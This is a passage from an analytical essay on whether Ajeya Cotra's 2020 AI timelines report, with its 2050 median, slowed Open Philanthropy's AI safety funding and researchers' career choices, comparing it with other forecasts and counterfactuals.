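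The date was only one cause. The foundation also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. Berger says technical grants increased in 2025 because more capable AI systems had made safety experiments more tractable, so the field was limited by money and people and no longer by a shortage of good research ideas. If Berger is right, some of the money could not have been well spent in 2021, whatever Cotra had written.

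Berger also describes his own mistake, which doesn't involve Cotra's report. He spent most of his career at the foundation on global health and was at first sceptical that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In each of the last few years, he writes, he had expected on some level that AI progress would probably slow down. People with short timelines had predicted events much better than he had. His expectation of a slowdown could make him cautious without a 2050 forecast. He would probably have been more cautious without Cotra's report, since it argued for steady growth.

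The foundation did not set up a team to plan for AI arriving within a few years until 2025, and its other AI teams continue to hedge across different dates. This seems to conflict with Karnofsky's account of planning for three-year and five-year scenarios from 2016 onwards, though an executive can plan for such scenarios without a standing team. If the foundation had staffed such a team in 2020, it would have had somewhere to put the money that short timelines seemed to call for.

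Early money could have mattered a great deal. Coefficient Giving now argues that funds received today are worth more than funds in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Berger's best example is a programme that trains AI safety researchers, now called MATS. The foundation first funded it in 2019, with $250,000, when it was a side project of some Stanford students. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But this example also supports Karnofsky's position. The grant was a slow investment in people, which a late date favours, and it has produced results before any transformative AI has arrived.

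### Whose word to trust

Nearly everyone who testified had an interest in the answer. Yudkowsky's institute had sought the foundation's money, and he had publicly rejected Cotra's method. Karnofsky was defending his own record. Shah's former research centre had been partly funded by the foundation, and Shlegeris runs an organisation for which the foundation's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years. Their statements are most useful where they go against those interests, as when Shah accepts the 30-year summary, Berger admits the slow start, or Yudkowsky concedes some ground on the superforecasters. They are least useful on proportions and motives; for example, Shlegeris's claim that most of the money targeted early arrival is an impression, and he said he wasn't sure how to make it precise.

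The foundation's internal documents could provide better evidence. Its staff investigate a grant before approving it, and their memos from 2016 to 2022 should show whether they assumed an arrival date for AI, whose date it was, and whether Cotra's report changed it after September 2020. Researchers could then estimate the latest arrival date at which each grant would still have been worth making, and add up the dollars for each date. If Shlegeris is right, most of the money would still have gone to grants worth making only if AI arrived within 20 years. If Yudkowsky is right, that amount should fall after the report, and staff should have rejected some applications because they depended on an early date.

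Sorting the grants would leave room for argument, because a grant such as the one to MATS fits almost every category. The budget would be easier to interpret, since the foundation's leaders decided each year how to divide money between AI and their other causes, and Cotra had said in advance that her forecast could change that decision. A planning document from 2020 or 2021 that cited 2050 as a reason to hold AI spending down would come close to proving Yudkowsky's charge. Nobody in the thread produced such a document, and the foundation's staff didn't produce the documents that would rule it out.

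## Whether it encouraged slow research and long career plans

The foundation's files could show how it chose its grants, but there is no such record of why a student decided in 2021 to start a doctorate. The report slowed safety research through such students only if they believed its forecast date, therefore chose work that takes decades to become useful, and achieved less than they would have with quicker work.

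### Who took the date on trust

Shah attributed deference to the foundation mainly to its staff's reputation. He added in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that people who defer to it tend to underestimate how much they do so, as do people who defer to Yudkowsky. If he is right, people's claims to have thought independently are weak evidence that they did.

People who were around at the time argued about this in the comments on a post by Shlegeris (2025). *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* argues that people who ask AI companies for cheap safety measures have an advantage over those who campaign for radical change, because company staff know enough to catch a bad argument. Yudkowsky replied by asking how the "moderates" at Open Philanthropy had come to believe in a median of 2050, and answered that moderates are selected for holding pleasant, moderate-sounding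 opinions.

The commenter williawa remembered it differently. They had found the report interesting and useful as one data point among others, but it hardly changed their view of when AI would arrive and did not change their view of what people should do. Most of their acquaintances had read it the same way. Another commenter replied that williawa did not realise how influential the report had been in the foundation's circles, or how much control the foundation had over effective altruism. A third said this did not match their experience in 2022, but that 2021 or another social circle might have been different.

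The commenter who alleged control gave examples, such as the foundation's say in who ran other organisations and grant decisions so opaque that applicants had to guess what was in fashion, but none concerned timelines. The commenter replied that a powerful funder can get conformity on a subject without punishing dissent on it, just as people flatter a dictator's clothes without being asked. That may be true, but it would imply conformity on every subject, so we can't use it to tell whether people conformed on timelines.

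Cotra's account from August 2022 is better evidence, because she wrote it before ChatGPT and more than three years before the argument about the report's effects on funding. She said that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong since 2020. People constantly told her that her timelines were too long and very rarely that they were too short, although she thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have called them too short. Most of her friends had a gut feeling that AI was coming soon. So the people closest to the report mostly disagreed with its date because they expected AI sooner.

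Newcomers may have been more trusting of Cotra's report, whose headline date was 2050. When people asked Kokotajlo, her best-known friendly critic, for his views on timelines, he first asked whether they had read the report and, if they hadn't, began by explaining her framework.

People also repeated the date without its probabilities. When Cotra revised her forecast, Stein-Perlman (2022) linked to it on the EA Forum under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader, Yonatan Cale, asked him to add either "median" or the 15% chance of TAI by 2030 to the title, so that nobody would think they were safe until 2040. Stein-Perlman answered that he had removed "median" because the title was too long to fit on one line of the front page.

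### What people wrote about their choices

If the report had pushed people into slow research, some of them would probably have cited it as a reason. Documents from around that time mostly cite forecasts as a reason to start soon.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the clearest written link between Cotra's forecast and the choice of research topic. It cites her work as the kind of research that helps people decide how to act. For example, it says that safety research on current machine-learning methods is more likely to matter if timelines are short. A reader who was sure that transformative AI would arrive in 2050 could conclude that such research was a poor use of time, but the passage does not recommend planning for a late date.

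In August 2022, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours published its main article on AI risk, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022). According to *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile*, there was a "nontrivial chance" of transformative AI within 15 years, so people should start preparing. The summary mentions that one forecaster had recently revised her predictions. This was almost certainly Cotra, whose revision had come out earlier that month. The summary also estimated that only about 400 people were working directly on alignment, and pointed readers to careers in technical safety research and AI governance.

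Advice about doctorates shows the same thing. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that a reader's fit with a particular PhD matters more than anyone's median forecast for AI's arrival. It warns readers not to treat Metaculus's median, then July 2027, as a fixed date, so the post was reassuring people who feared that AI would arrive before they graduated. One reader with short timelines objected that the post would push more people into doctorates when fewer should start them.

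People also had reasons for slow careers that were unrelated to Cotra's report. A commenter in another discussion of doctorates said they often heard aspiring safety researchers say they would have basically no impact if AI came very soon. Someone who believes this has a reason to plan for AI arriving later, regardless of the forecasts.

Cotra was promoting work that could start at once. In May 2021 she told Filan that she spent about two thirds of her time describing safety projects she wanted hundreds of people to work on. Her favourite was to practise supervising models that were already better than many people at some task. For example, researchers could study how trainers can get honest and helpful legal advice from a model that knows more law than they do. She also wanted somebody to design tests whose results would trigger safety measures or a pause. Both projects make sense if AI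 might come soon.

Cotra said the machine learning she had picked up while writing the report, and the researchers she had met, helped her choose these projects, but the timelines hadn't. When Filan asked what people should do differently in their own lives, she said she had made no particular decisions differently because of the forecast. In 2022 she was still unsure how much it mattered for decisions which date in her range was right, and she thought her career choices since 2020 looked at least as good on shorter timelines.

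Cotra did expect shorter timelines to make her and many others "more forceful and less sheepish" about urgency when recruiting people to work on AI safety or policy. This is the best evidence that the report's later date did harm, because it implies that for two years some of the people best placed to recruit had been less insistent than they might have been. The number of recruits lost as a result is unknown.

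None of these documents gives 2050 as a reason to choose slow work, and the critics in the two threads named no researcher who had done so. But people seldom publish their reasons for choosing a career or write about the jobs they decided against. Career advisers' notes from 2020 to 2022 would be a better place to look.

### How one forecast supported both haste and patience

A simple calculation shows why Cotra's readers could draw opposite conclusions without misreading her. Suppose somebody in 2020 must choose between a fast project, which helps only if transformative AI arrives before 2036, and a slow one, which helps only if it arrives later. Let p be the probability of the early arrival. Let L, the leverage, be how many times more good the fast project does when it helps than the slow one does when it helps. The fast project is the better choice when p × L is greater than 1 − p, or

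L > (1 − p) ÷ p

| Probability of arrival by 2036 | Leverage the fast project needs |
|---|---|
| 2% (the lowest Cotra thought defensible in 2020) | 49 |
| 10% (Karnofsky's minimum in 2016) | 9 |
| 18% (Cotra in 2020) | 4.6 |
| 35% (Cotra in 2022) | 1.9 |
| 45% (the highest she thought defensible in 2020) | 1.2 |

At 18%, the fast project is the better choice only if it has more than about 4.6 times the leverage of the slow one. Cotra's report did not estimate leverage, so readers could not make this choice from the report alone. One contributor to the EA Forum has argued that a year of safety work now is worth three to ten times as much as a year of safety work a decade later. This is not quite the same ratio, but the range includes values above and below 4.6.

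The probability was also uncertain. In her interview with Filan, Cotra changed inputs in her spreadsheet. The model's figure for 2036 rose from about 20% to 25% when she assumed that spending doubled every year, and fell to 12% when she assumed that algorithms stopped improving. With those changes alone, the required leverage ranged from 3 to about 7.

Suppose, with hindsight, that the right probability in 2020 was 50%. Then any fast project with a leverage above 1 was the better choice, and the report's 18% would have misled only people whose fast option had a leverage between 1 and 4.6. A reader who remembered only "2050" and took it to mean nothing would happen before then could have gone much further wrong, because at a probability of zero, no amount of leverage would justify a fast project.

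The calculation also assumes that the slow project's value is fixed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that the money and people available can increase over time. It estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year in the past. At 10%, resources quadruple in 15 years, and if the slow project's payoff grows with them, the leverage a fast project needs at p = 18% rises from 4.6 to about 19.

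On the other side, early work is more neglected, and AI systems are probably more likely to seize control if they arrive suddenly. Forethought concludes that work to prevent a takeover has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years. Researchers who can start now should lean towards the early end of that range and funders towards the late end, because money takes time to spend well. Work on improving the future once a takeover has been avoided has the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away. So people who agree about the date can reasonably make different plans.

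Most real projects would help in both cases. A five-year doctorate begun in 2020 would have ended in 2025, well before 2036, so it counts as fast in this illustration. The criticism of the report is strongest for work that takes a generation, such as outreach in high schools. Cotra had told Filan she would favour such outreach more only if an early arrival looked implausible.

### Whether slow work turned out worse

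The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that people in the field underrate slow projects, and his 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*, gives examples that paid off. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord that he was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant. That field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want their advice. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book about the largest risks to humanity, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now meets people working on those risks who say the book inspired them.

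An advocate of slow work picked these successes, and both began before Cotra's report, so they can't show that slow projects begun because of it did well on average. But they show that work lasting five to ten years could produce useful results before transformative AI arrived, as did the foundation's early grant for training safety researchers. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI comes first.

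Expecting AI soon did not guarantee useful research either. A sympathetic commenter in Yudkowsky's thread said that many of MIRI's research directions hadn't aged well. Nobody seems to have compared fast and slow safety projects that began between 2020 and 2022, which would be necessary to show that the slow ones did worse.

### The cost of dates that are too early

Ord let short timelines stop him from doing slow work, which is the opposite of the mistake Yudkowsky alleges. After *The Precipice* came out, he thought there wasn't time to write another book, but he now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth.

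Early dates can also damage credibility. Ord expects some loss of credibility in 2027, because the media reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a sharp prediction when it was meant as an illustration. Yudkowsky said in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that the title *AI 2027* sacrificed credibility for "short-term gains". Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had complained in time, and Yudkowsky accepted that his silence might have been an error. Another commenter thought nobody would mind the title if AI no longer looked like a normal technology by the end of 2027.

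In 2021 Cotra told Filan that people she respected also feared that if her report looked too official, somebody prominent in technology might tweet it and attract more investment in making AI more capable. She wasn't fully convinced, but this was one reason the report stayed a draft. If the fear was reasonable with a median forecast of 2050, it would have been more reasonable with one of 2031.

Anthropic expected something like a "country of geniuses" in a data centre by early 2027, and other prominent forecasts also pointed to 2027. A commenter in Yudkowsky's thread defended Cotra by arguing that if these forecasts turn out to be much too early, she deserves credit for pushing against them as well as blame for a date that was too late. That is a fair way to score forecasts, but it is harder to show that she restrained anyone, since Anthropic's Amodei had been one of her advisers and Kokotajlo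 knew her model as well as anyone.

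## What people would have believed without the report

Yudkowsky and the report's defenders mostly agree about what Cotra forecast, but he compares it with his own view that transformative AI was coming sooner and would probably kill everyone. Her defenders compare it with the view of most researchers and funders in 2020, who thought such AI was even further off, if they thought about it at all.

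### The expert on the sinking ship

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky argued that a mild warning from a respectable person makes people less likely to act on an urgent one. He imagined shouting at passengers to get to the lifeboats after their steamship has hit an iceberg. A few of them begin to pay attention. Then somebody in a much more expensive suit says that, on their own expert analysis, there is a 10% chance that the ship will sink as early as next week, and a 25% chance that this would cause real harm, such as passengers having to swim to the next port. The 10% is a mocking reference to Open Philanthropy's public estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036.

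Yudkowsky accepted that the comparison was incomplete, since the person in the suit might also tell the crew to prepare for an early sinking. He said that whether this excuses the person depends on what would have happened without them. He guessed that the foundation believed even fewer people would have taken MIRI seriously without it. He doubted this, writing that "the only thing that broke the logjam was ChatGPT", and thought the foundation's influence after that was strongly harmful.

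Shlegeris thought the comparison failed for a different reason, that the person in the suit was also one of the main people acting on the possibility of an early sinking. His objection concerns how the foundation spent its money. Whether the comparison fits the report itself depends on whether people were already acting on that possibility when Cotra wrote it.

### People who already expected AI sooner

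In 2017 Toby Ord ran an exercise with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that studied threats to humanity's survival. Each person drew a curve showing the probability that AGI would have arrived by each future year, without seeing anyone else's. Ord looked the curves up for *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* and reported the eight medians as 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of these eight is 2034, and removing any one of them doesn't change it. Ord's own was one of the 2034s.

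Yudkowsky had accused effective altruists in Oxford of holding the same late dates as the foundation, and Ord concluded that Yudkowsky was wrong about them. The sample was small and did not include the institute's director, Nick Bostrom. It may also have included people Yudkowsky was not accusing, since he said that by "Oxford EA" he meant people like MacAskill and Ord, and that Bostrom was much further removed from the movement. But Ord was certainly one of the people he meant, and Ord's date was 16 years earlier than Cotra's. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because AGI could arrive some years before the economic boom that defines TAI in her report.

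What people would have believed may also have depended on the year. MacAskill remembers a "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", when DeepMind's Go programs had alarmed people and a couple of leading safety researchers argued that AI might be five years away. He thinks those researchers were right that scaling up models would work but expected AI too soon. He also recalls that many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff, expected AI in 10 to 20 years, or between 2027 and 2037.

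The commenter who described the confidential 2018 talk on short timelines thought such secrecy was a significant part of how the foundation formed and signalled its beliefs. Another commenter pointed out that advisers to the foundation had earned outsized investment returns by betting on faster AI progress than the markets expected. A third remembered Cotra mentioning in her report's footnotes that advisers she respected had shorter timelines than hers. A careful reader of her draft could therefore have learned that people near the foundation expected transformative AI sooner than her median date.

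Most of this evidence is memory from December 2025, when people were proud of having expected AI early. Ord's curves are better evidence because people drew them in 2017. Someone in the thread wished that people would publish "hashes" of beliefs they have to keep private. A hash is a short code computed from a text that lets the writer prove later that the text existed, without revealing it now. A hash from the 2018 talk would have been useful here, since the commenter who attended gave no dates and "short" could mean five years or twenty.

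For people with medians in the 2030s, Cotra's median of 2050 could only have been a reason to relax, and there is little sign that they took it as one. But Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, gave a median of 2060 in 2021, later than hers. He had already read her report, so we don't know what he would have said without it.

### People who expected it later

Open Philanthropy published a second forecast six months after Cotra posted hers, and it put AI much further away. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what someone should believe in 2021 about when AGI will arrive if they had been in isolation since 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person hears how much effort and computation the field has used, and that it has not yet built AGI.

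He treated each year of research as a trial that might have succeeded. In the simplest version of his calculation, the 64 failures up to 2020 give

chance of AGI by 2036 = 16 ÷ (X + 79)

where 1 in X is the chance that a person in 1956 would have given to success in the first year. Laplace's rule, an old formula for this kind of problem, sets X at 2 and gives 20%. Davidson thought it absurd to give the first year a 50% chance. He compared AGI with other ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to build and chose 1 in 300 as a central value, which gives 4%. Counting trials by researchers' working time instead of calendar years raised the figure to 8%, and counting them by growth in computation raised it to 15%. His overall estimate was 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible, and 20% by 2100.

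The top of Davidson's range for 2036 is 18%, the same as Cotra's central estimate, and hers was for a harder milestone. Davidson meant his forecast as a starting point that people should adjust for evidence about how close AI was, so the two don't contradict each other. Cotra's report was the foundation's main attempt to supply that evidence. Without it, the foundation's best-developed figure would have been Davidson's 8%.

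Outside the foundation, AI researchers also gave late dates. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) lists three expert surveys from 2017 to 2019, with median dates for human-level machine intelligence of 2060, 2061 and 2068. Respondents estimated when machines would outperform people at every task, a higher bar than TAI, so researchers who agreed with Cotra about TAI could still have given a date somewhat after 2050. A commenter in Yudkowsky's thread wrote that even many senior researchers at OpenAI had not been sure their methods would scale up to more powerful systems. Another remembered that plenty of effective altruists had longer timelines than Cotra's, and that some had found it reasonable to put much probability on dates after 2100, which her report argued against.

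Superforecasters predicted even later dates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making and debating predictions in teams. One question was when a single system would be able to pass as human in a two-hour test with a judge trying to tell the difference, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The median answer was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. On the public site Metaculus, the median for a stricter version of the question was 2040 on the day the tournament closed.

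The superforecasters were most wrong about the cost of training. According to a commenter in Yudkowsky's thread, they predicted that the largest training run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Judging by Dean's estimates, the largest run of 2024 cost about twenty times what they had predicted. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* lists their reasons. They argued that costs had seemed stuck at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that developers were running out of text to train on. Some suspected that the recent spending was researchers showing off and that companies would soon spend more sensibly.

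Hadshar also put the superforecasters' inputs into a later Epoch AI model, which estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of from the brain. The median date for TAI was 2065, compared with 2036 using Epoch's own inputs. So the superforecasters' late dates don't depend on anything peculiar to Cotra's method, and someone who rejected her anchors but shared the superforecasters' view of spending would have expected TAI even later than she did.

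The tournament also gives the most direct evidence of how Cotra's report affected people outside her circle. Teams cited the report and Karnofsky's articles among their reasons for expecting AI sooner. One team said its members split on training costs mainly between those who applied a modest multiplier to present costs and those who "follow Cotra" in predicting fast growth. In the tournament, then, forecasters used the report to argue for shorter timelines, and most did not move far enough towards its view.

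Yudkowsky said the superforecasters had given a 1% chance of olympiad gold by 2025, and a reply in the thread put their forecast at 5% or more. Both figures were wrong, though his was closer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave 2.3% to the result that AI systems achieved in July 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the AI experts gave 24.6%.

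According to the same thread, Christiano, one of the foundation's advisers, had given the olympiad result an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky had given it 16%. So Yudkowsky did best, and Christiano did about as well as the AI experts and much better than the superforecasters.

Here are the medians that people had given by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT:

| Who | When | Milestone | Median |
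|---|---|---|---|
| Eight staff of the Future of Humanity Institute | 2017 | AGI | 2034 |
| Metaculus | October 2022 | "Strong" AGI | 2040 |
| Experts in the tournament | October 2022 | The four-part test | 2046 |
| Cotra | 2020 | TAI | 2050 |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | TAI | 2060 |
| Superforecasters | October 2022 | The four-part test | 2060 |
| AI researchers, in three surveys | 2017 to 2019 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2060 to 2068 |

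The milestones differ between rows, so a gap of a few years means little, but the gap of about 30 years between the top and bottom rows is too large to be explained by definitions. Cotra's date was in the middle, and would have seemed late to the people in the first row and early to nearly everyone in the last three.

### What ChatGPT changed

The record only partly supports Yudkowsky's claim that only ChatGPT changed minds. If he is right, the report did little good, because the people it might have persuaded had to wait for a product they could try. But by August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Cotra had shortened her own median timeline by ten years, and well before then she had noticed very short timelines becoming much more common on LessWrong. The Metaculus median of 2040 also predates ChatGPT. These people already followed AI closely, though, and some of them had read Cotra.

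People who followed it less closely did not all change their minds at once. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its tournament participants between November 2022 and February 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so many of them probably answered after hearing of it or using it. The superforecasters still gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, and the AI experts gave it 20%. For years afterwards, Berger, who now runs the foundation, continued to half-expect AI progress to slow.

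Yudkowsky may have meant the wider public and governments, and he is probably right about them. He cited no polls or policy documents, but few voters or ministers had heard of a draft report that its own author asked people not to share widely, so it can't have misled many of them either. OpenAI would have released ChatGPT whether or not Cotra had written the report, so the report had about 26 months, from September 2020 to November 2022, to affect general opinion. Its effect on a few dozen grantmakers and researchers in those months could have lasted longer, since an organisation that wasn't funded in 2021 would have no staff in 2024.

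### Four alternatives

| Alternative | How the actual report compares | Evidence that the alternative was realistic |
|---|---|---|
| No report | Helpful if people had relied on surveys or on Davidson's 8%; harmful if they had relied on the Oxford staff's dates | Good. People recorded both sets of views before ChatGPT |
| The same report with faster algorithmic progress | Harmful, by up to 12 years on the main anchor | Mixed. Some results published by 2020 showed gains that fast, but the main trend Cotra used did not |
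| The same report, labelled as speculative | Slightly harmful at most | Mixed. Cotra did label it a draft, and readers dropped the label |
| Funders persuaded by MIRI | Harmful, if MIRI's advice was good | Very weak. Yudkowsky himself did not expect to persuade them |

The report could easily never have been written, judging by what Cotra told Wiblin. She said Karnofsky drove much of her work because he wanted to work out timelines and the routes to an AI takeover for himself. She thought it "pretty unlikely" that the foundation would have gone so deep into its own research on AI strategy under someone else. It would have paid a place like the Future of Humanity Institute to do the work.

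A report from the Oxford institute might have given the field an earlier date than Cotra's, since the midpoint among the institute's staff was 2034. That possibility is awkward for her defenders. But the eight curves were personal judgements that nobody had published or defended, and a researcher who had to justify a date to sceptical reviewers in 2020 would have had the same thin data on algorithms as Cotra. The institute might also have published no report at all.

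If Karnofsky had still been in charge and only Cotra's report had been missing, the foundation would probably have used Davidson's forecast of an 8% chance of AI by 2036, since it had commissioned his work and Karnofsky thought AI by 2060 was about as likely as not. In the earlier illustration, where a dollar does four times as much good if AI arrives by 2036, a funder would expect 26% of the good to come from the early case at Davidson's 8%, 47% at Cotra's 18%, and about 80% at the roughly even odds that Ord's group implied. So Cotra's report nearly doubled the weight a funder should give to early AI if Davidson's forecast would otherwise have been used, but cut it by almost half if the Ord group's would have been.

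Most critics who call the report a damaging mistake are comparing it with a forecast that assumes faster algorithmic progress. With threefold yearly gains and no limit on the total, the date for the medium-horizon anchor moves from about 2044 to about 2032. Hernandez and Brown had reported some gains that fast in the 2020 study that Cotra relied on. The Transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, matched a translation model from three years earlier with about 61 times less training compute, a gain of nearly fourfold a year. AlphaZero, a DeepMind game program, matched its predecessor from a year earlier with about eight times less. But each of these results compared only two systems, while the image-recognition trend rested on six.

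If Cotra had used that trend without slowing it down, the worked example would have ended about six years earlier, in 2043. A cautious author working from the published data would therefore probably have put the median around the early 2040s, close to Cotra's own median two years later. An author who gave the translation and game results more weight and dropped the limit on total gains could have defended a date in the 2030s.

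Kokotajlo got to about 2030 soon after reading Cotra's draft, but mainly by lowering the compute requirement based on his own judgement. The foundation might not have adopted a median of 2032 even if Cotra had given it one, since that was outside the range Karnofsky considered reasonable in 2021.

Yudkowsky said he could probably have accepted a version of the report that was labelled speculative. One reply called his judgement of the actual report weirdly harsh, since Cotra had never claimed much confidence in its assumptions or dates. She had already labelled it a work in progress, but her forecast was repeated without her warnings. The EA Forum title, for example, left out the word "median".

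A harsher label would have been harder to ignore, but Yudkowsky's main complaint is that staff told MIRI in person that the report represented the foundation's view. People who trusted the forecast in private would not have trusted it less because of a label at the top of the report. The label might have helped readers outside the foundation, who knew the report mostly through summaries.

The sinking ship analogy compares the report with a world in which MIRI had persuaded funders, since the person shouting about lifeboats is plainly Yudkowsky. By that comparison, almost any report that gave a date would look harmful, including one with a median of 2035. The comparison also assumes that the money would have done good once MIRI's view prevailed, but Karnofsky thinks that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made the foundation's decisions worse.

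The larger problem is that nobody has described how Open Philanthropy would have come to accept MIRI's advice without the report. Yudkowsky said in the thread that his 2021 essay against the method seems to have had roughly no effect on the foundation, as he had predicted, and that he made no further effort because he thought the organisation was "irredeemably broken". By one account, academics were meanwhile telling its staff that MIRI's people were cranks. If so, the foundation would have rejected MIRI's advice even without Cotra's report.
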